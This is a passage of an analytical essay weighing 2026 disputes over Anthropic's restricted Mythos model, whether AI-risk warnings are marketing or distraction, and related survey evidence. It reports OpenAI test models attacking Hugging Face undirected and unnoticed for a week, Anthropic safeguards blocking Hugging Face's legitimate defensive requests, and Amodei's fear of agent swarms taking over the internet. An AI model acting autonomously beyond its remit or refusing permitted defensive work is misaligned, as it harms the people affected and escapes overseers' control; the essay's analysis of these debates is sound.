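But finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and judged Mythos a major advance in exploiting flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that this ability was also what had worried Anthropic most, and that Mythos could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. So Schneier may be right about finding flaws without undermining Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model.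 Anthropic did invite confusion between the two skills by publicising how many flaws Mythos had found.

Those counts are the hardest part of its claims to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers, who had confirmed patches for only 97. Schneier thought there was something "fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers can exploit an unpatched flaw once it is published. Until the patches arrive, though, outsiders mostly have to take the total of ten thousand on trust.

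A cyberattack in July removed some of the doubt about whether such abilities matter outside a simulation. Models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, and OpenAI did not learn of it for a week. The models were not Anthropic's, so the attack doesn't confirm any particular claim about Mythos, but it does make the general warning difficult to dismiss as advertising.

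### Was Anthropic right to withhold it?

The case for keeping a dangerous model from the public depends on whether defenders who get it first can repair their software before attackers have anything as good. Security researchers follow the same logic when they report a flaw privately and wait for a patch. OpenAI claimed to be doing this with GPT-2, but EFF called the analogy useless because no software maker could patch the public's willingness to believe fake news. The analogy fits Mythos much better because the faulty software has maintainers who can fix it. Zhang's argument for openness also doesn't apply easily to Mythos. People are harder to fool once they know that photographs can be faked, but a flawed server stays vulnerable until someone repairs it, even if its owner knows about hackers.

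The weakness in the case is that Anthropic gained little time. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos within a month, and two weeks later open-source maintainers had confirmed fewer than a hundred patches. Some of the partners may have fixed much more of their own software, which the open-source figures don't cover. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks predicted in April that similar models would be in circulation within weeks or months, and she was right about the pace, though she had a stake in the matter because her company sells security products and was one of the Glasswing partners.

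Restricting access also leaves out defenders who are not on the list. The institute found that Mythos kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. That many tokens would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at Anthropic's listed prices, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. Willison (2026), an independent developer who thought the institute had backed up Anthropic's claims, relayed the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that a defender has to spend more on finding holes than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A large bank can probably afford that, but a volunteer who maintains a free program can do it only if somebody else pays. This is a reason to take Anthropic's credits seriously and to worry about anyone who didn't receive them.

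Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was fighting off the attack in July, it tried to use Anthropic's models, but their overly cautious safeguards blocked its requests. It used an open Chinese model instead.

On balance a short restriction was reasonable, and Anthropic kept it fairly short. It had made wider access conditional on better safeguards, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but passes risky requests to a weaker one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The dates are consistent both with a long build-up to a product launch, as a suspicious reader would see it, and with Anthropic's account that it was waiting for better safeguards. Outsiders would have to test the safeguards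 to know whether they justified the change.

### Did the warning sell anything?

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who runs a network for responsible AI, applied the term FUD to Mythos in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (2026). The essay argues that AI companies spread fear of their own products so that they appear to be the only people who can be trusted to build and even regulate them. A company might plausibly gain this way, but Kherroubi Garcia concluded that readers should see such announcements as nothing but a way to manufacture public trust, and did not discuss the institute's tests, which had been public for nearly two months. No result could count against a theory that treats every warning as marketing, so the theory has the same fault as the vague warnings it is used to criticise. The essay also lists a 2023 call for a pause in AI training as an example of the strategy,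 although the call came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation with no model to sell.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made a more careful argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). An Anthropic researcher who had resigned insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Investors who have put enormous sums into AI need to believe that it is enormously powerful, and a sincere prediction of disaster supports that belief. This explains why companies might tolerate or repeat such warnings even if nobody made them up. It also means that proof of sincerity would not refute the charge.

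Anthropic got publicity that few companies could buy. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* relayed a report that senior American officials, including Jerome Powell and Scott Bessent, had met bank executives to discuss Mythos. Anthropic has also used danger in its advertising. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a July commercial about asking "hard questions" of the technology.

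Anthropic also kept its best model from most potential paying customers for two months. In June the US government barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI went ahead with an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one security benchmark. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently. If Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the restriction, they were a costly way to market its models. The government later allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

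None of this shows whether the announcement raised sales. To find out, someone would have to compare Anthropic's orders with those it would have received if it had launched the same model quietly. A model that good would have attracted customers anyway. Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, and buyers may have paid it because the warnings impressed them or because the model wrote better software.

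## The charge that calls to slow AI are a plot or a distraction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X. He called for a pause in AI development before "superhuman" systems escaped their makers' control, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

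Within days, Anthropic's chief executive himself asked for a slowdown, though not a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

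The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and Altman joined Amodei in calling for regulation and for independent tests before release.

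President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

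Rivals who agree to hold back a product may break the law even if they mean well. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Speeches in favour of an idea are weak evidence of an agreement. But OpenAI's representatives told reporters they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, which is closer to what the subscribers would have to prove.

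Trump met the heads of the AI companies on 29 September. They agreed on voluntary standards that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### Alexander's three replies

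In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published that October, Alexander answered people who saw a conspiracy by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

To support the first reply, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10% or higher. He adds that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Katja Grace, who led the survey, has run it four times and defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

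The 2023 round shows how much the result depends on wording. It drew 2,778 responses, about 15% of the people invited. Grace's team asked 1,321 of them what probability they put on future AI advances causing the outcome Alexander quotes. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Across the different versions of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The "more than half" of 2024 may therefore reflect growing worry, or only the choice of version.

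Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that framing the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. A low response rate is the more serious problem, since worried researchers may be more willing to answer. Self-selection can shift such numbers a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began.

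Grace's sample is far broader than that audience. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more. Even if everyone who didn't respond thought it was lower, that half would still be about one in thirteen of all the researchers invited. So the survey is good evidence that people well outside the companies worry about extinction. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, which would take a comparable survey of company staff.

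Alexander's individual examples are mixed. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, is not worried, but he runs a $3 billion AI company and so has an interest in opposing calls to slow AI.

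Warnings from people who risked or gave up money when they left are better evidence, as with the firm in the worked example that loses customers by warning. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. But former employees of the same few companies have often drawn on the same colleagues and evidence, so their opinions are not fully independent.

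The second reply has strong historical support. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

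So Amodei cannot have invented the idea of a coordinated slowdown to help Anthropic's share sale. But a sincere belief can later become profitable, and he may have become more willing to act on this one once it did. He now writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

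A slowdown might keep the leading company in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a suspicious reader could take as an admission that this is the aim. He could also have meant that no company will slow down if its rivals don't have to, and this reading fits the rest of the essay better. In November, Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his strategy of setting an example for the industry works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds everyone up. He proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would bind the fastest company first unless that company had helped write them to exempt itself.

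Alexander's third reply, that the plot would be foolish, has some support. A company that frightens legislators may get rules it doesn't want. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) reports that AI shares fell after the September warnings. The companies also faced a lawsuit and an angry president.

But *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic went on to raise more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. The warnings plainly did not ruin the sale, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Companies also do foolish things, so this is the weakest of the three replies.

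### The distraction argument

None of Alexander's replies answers the charge that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, because it can distract from them without any plot. Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, thinks speculating about what the executives believe is a waste of time. Their warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, and she finds the timing convenient for them whether or not they meant it.

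Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate had again turned to existential risk at the expense of dangers that exist today. She gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people". This version of the charge is hard to dismiss, since legislators and reporters have limited time. A Senate committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the spring to superintelligence can't use it to examine targeting software or a program that unfairly rejects job applicants. Companies would also usually rather discuss products they haven't built than ones they could be sued over.

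In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the argument through a comparison with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to ask for more research into smoking, which delayed regulation without denying the findings outright. Kayser-Bril contends that AI companies found a new method, which is to draw attention to future harm instead of asking for more evidence of present harm.

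His main evidence is a change in what officials meant by "AI risk". A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

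The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the first event caused the last. ChatGPT had appeared in between, and European companies had their own reasons to want a weaker law. Kayser-Bril also remarks that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of catastrophe. He thinks the AI companies are being cunning when they don't do the same, but it might equally be that some of them are worried.

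Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, propose a different mechanism. They argue that "AI" names many unrelated technologies, and that alarm about it makes them sound like one creature with a will of its own, which people then blame for harms that particular companies chose to risk. Luccioni and LaCroix call the result a moral panic, meaning public outrage far greater than the actual harm. They argue that company leaders feed it because it hides their responsibility and, as in the dispute over Mythos, advertises the product's power. The point about responsibility holds even if the danger is real, but calling the alarm a panic assumes that it isn't.

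A company's own safety policy can also favour distant risks over present ones. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic's policy did so from the start. Criminals have meanwhile used Claude in fraud schemes.

### Testing whether it distracts

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument as premises and checks each one. In the paper's version, talk of existential risk has four effects, and anything with those effects distracts from present harms. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause and so has a stake in whether the argument holds.

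| Claimed effect of the talk | Their answer |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment did soar, but ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Executives dominate debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down; academics and others signed the extinction statement too |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Little evidence; present failures, such as Google's inaccurate AI images, still forced companies to respond |
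| Politicians legislate for future AI | Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophes |

They then argue that attention to one concern doesn't have to reduce attention to another, and that worry about extinction may even lead people to think about other risks. They cite a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be "some" distraction.

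Their analysis is persuasive against the idea that present harms dropped out of politics, but less so against Shoker's version of the argument. That version requires only one of the four effects, and it doesn't require that attention to present harms fell. Attention may have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise, and a list of bills that passed can't show how many others would have passed. Newsom's 2024 decisions are also limited evidence because they come from one governor in one year.

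For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while comparison groups read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Participants in every group worried considerably more about present harms than about catastrophe.

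This is the best evidence against the distraction argument, but only as it applies to the public. A person answering a survey can be very worried about two things without choosing between them, while a legislator has to choose which bill gets a hearing and which one to trade away, usually after hearing from lobbyists. Researchers would have to track hearings, staff time and amendments before and after a wave of warnings to find out whether the same holds in a legislature. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

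How much concern about AI's present harms competes with concern about losing control of AI depends partly on the law. Audits and incident-reporting rules can catch biased models as well as dangerous ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) found that people with either concern support many of the same proposals. They differ mainly over how likely AI is to escape control. But money spent on one research project can't be spent on another, so the complaint about distraction is stronger when it concerns research funding.

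### The charge reversed

Safety advocates make the same accusation against their opponents. Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, is a "doomer cult". Each line had long been in use, and its use jumped immediately after Coxon resigned.

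Many of the accounts belonged to the White House, a16z, or political groups with ties to the industry, such as Leading the Future. Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", though he concedes that safety groups are well funded too and deserve scepticism, and that some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry.

The evidence supports the claim about interests better than the suggestion of a coordinated campaign. A thread with 173 million views would bring out its opponents within hours even if nobody organised them. Johnston picked accounts because they were pushing the attacks, so his sample can't show how much of the whole backlash came from people with money at stake. He also has a side in the dispute. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November attack on Anthropic, include a Tyler Johnston who founded The Midas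 Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account.

The comparison with tobacco fits this accusation better than it fits Kayser-Bril's, because cigarette companies cast doubt on a danger rather than advertising one. An investor who calls AI risk a fantasy and asks for no regulation is using their method. The comparison is limited, however, because researchers could count smokers who had developed lung cancer by 1953, whereas there are no extinctions from AI to count. A person may therefore doubt this danger honestly, and an opponent who is paid to doubt it may still have good arguments.

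Both sides have plenty of money. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive called for regulation a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour strict AI laws.

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to a LessWrong discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. Tallinn agreed there that it was an open question whether the safety efforts his money supported had made up for the AI development it helped along. These investments do link the advocates to a company they are accused of fronting for, and Sacks's phrase would be fair if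 the advocates did what the company wanted.

Many of those who warn about AI also criticise the companies building it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, organised the statement. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the center had "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter said a week later that it had led the effort.

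According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center complained that Anthropic had told investors that self-improving AI was a core advantage, had dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The last complaint came a month after Anthropic's draft bill leaked. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, had gone further in *Anthropic delenda est*, calling Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company" because it persuades people that somebody can build superintelligence safely.

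By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed. The signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Elmore, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much AI safety work. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said they "disagree on almost everything".

Safety advocates tried to spoil Anthropic's share sale the day before it happened, which they probably wouldn't have done if they and the company were running one campaign. But a looser alliance could survive such a quarrel, and people who share a funder can still disagree in public. Some signatories also had business reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's Hugging Face distributes open models that compete with Claude.
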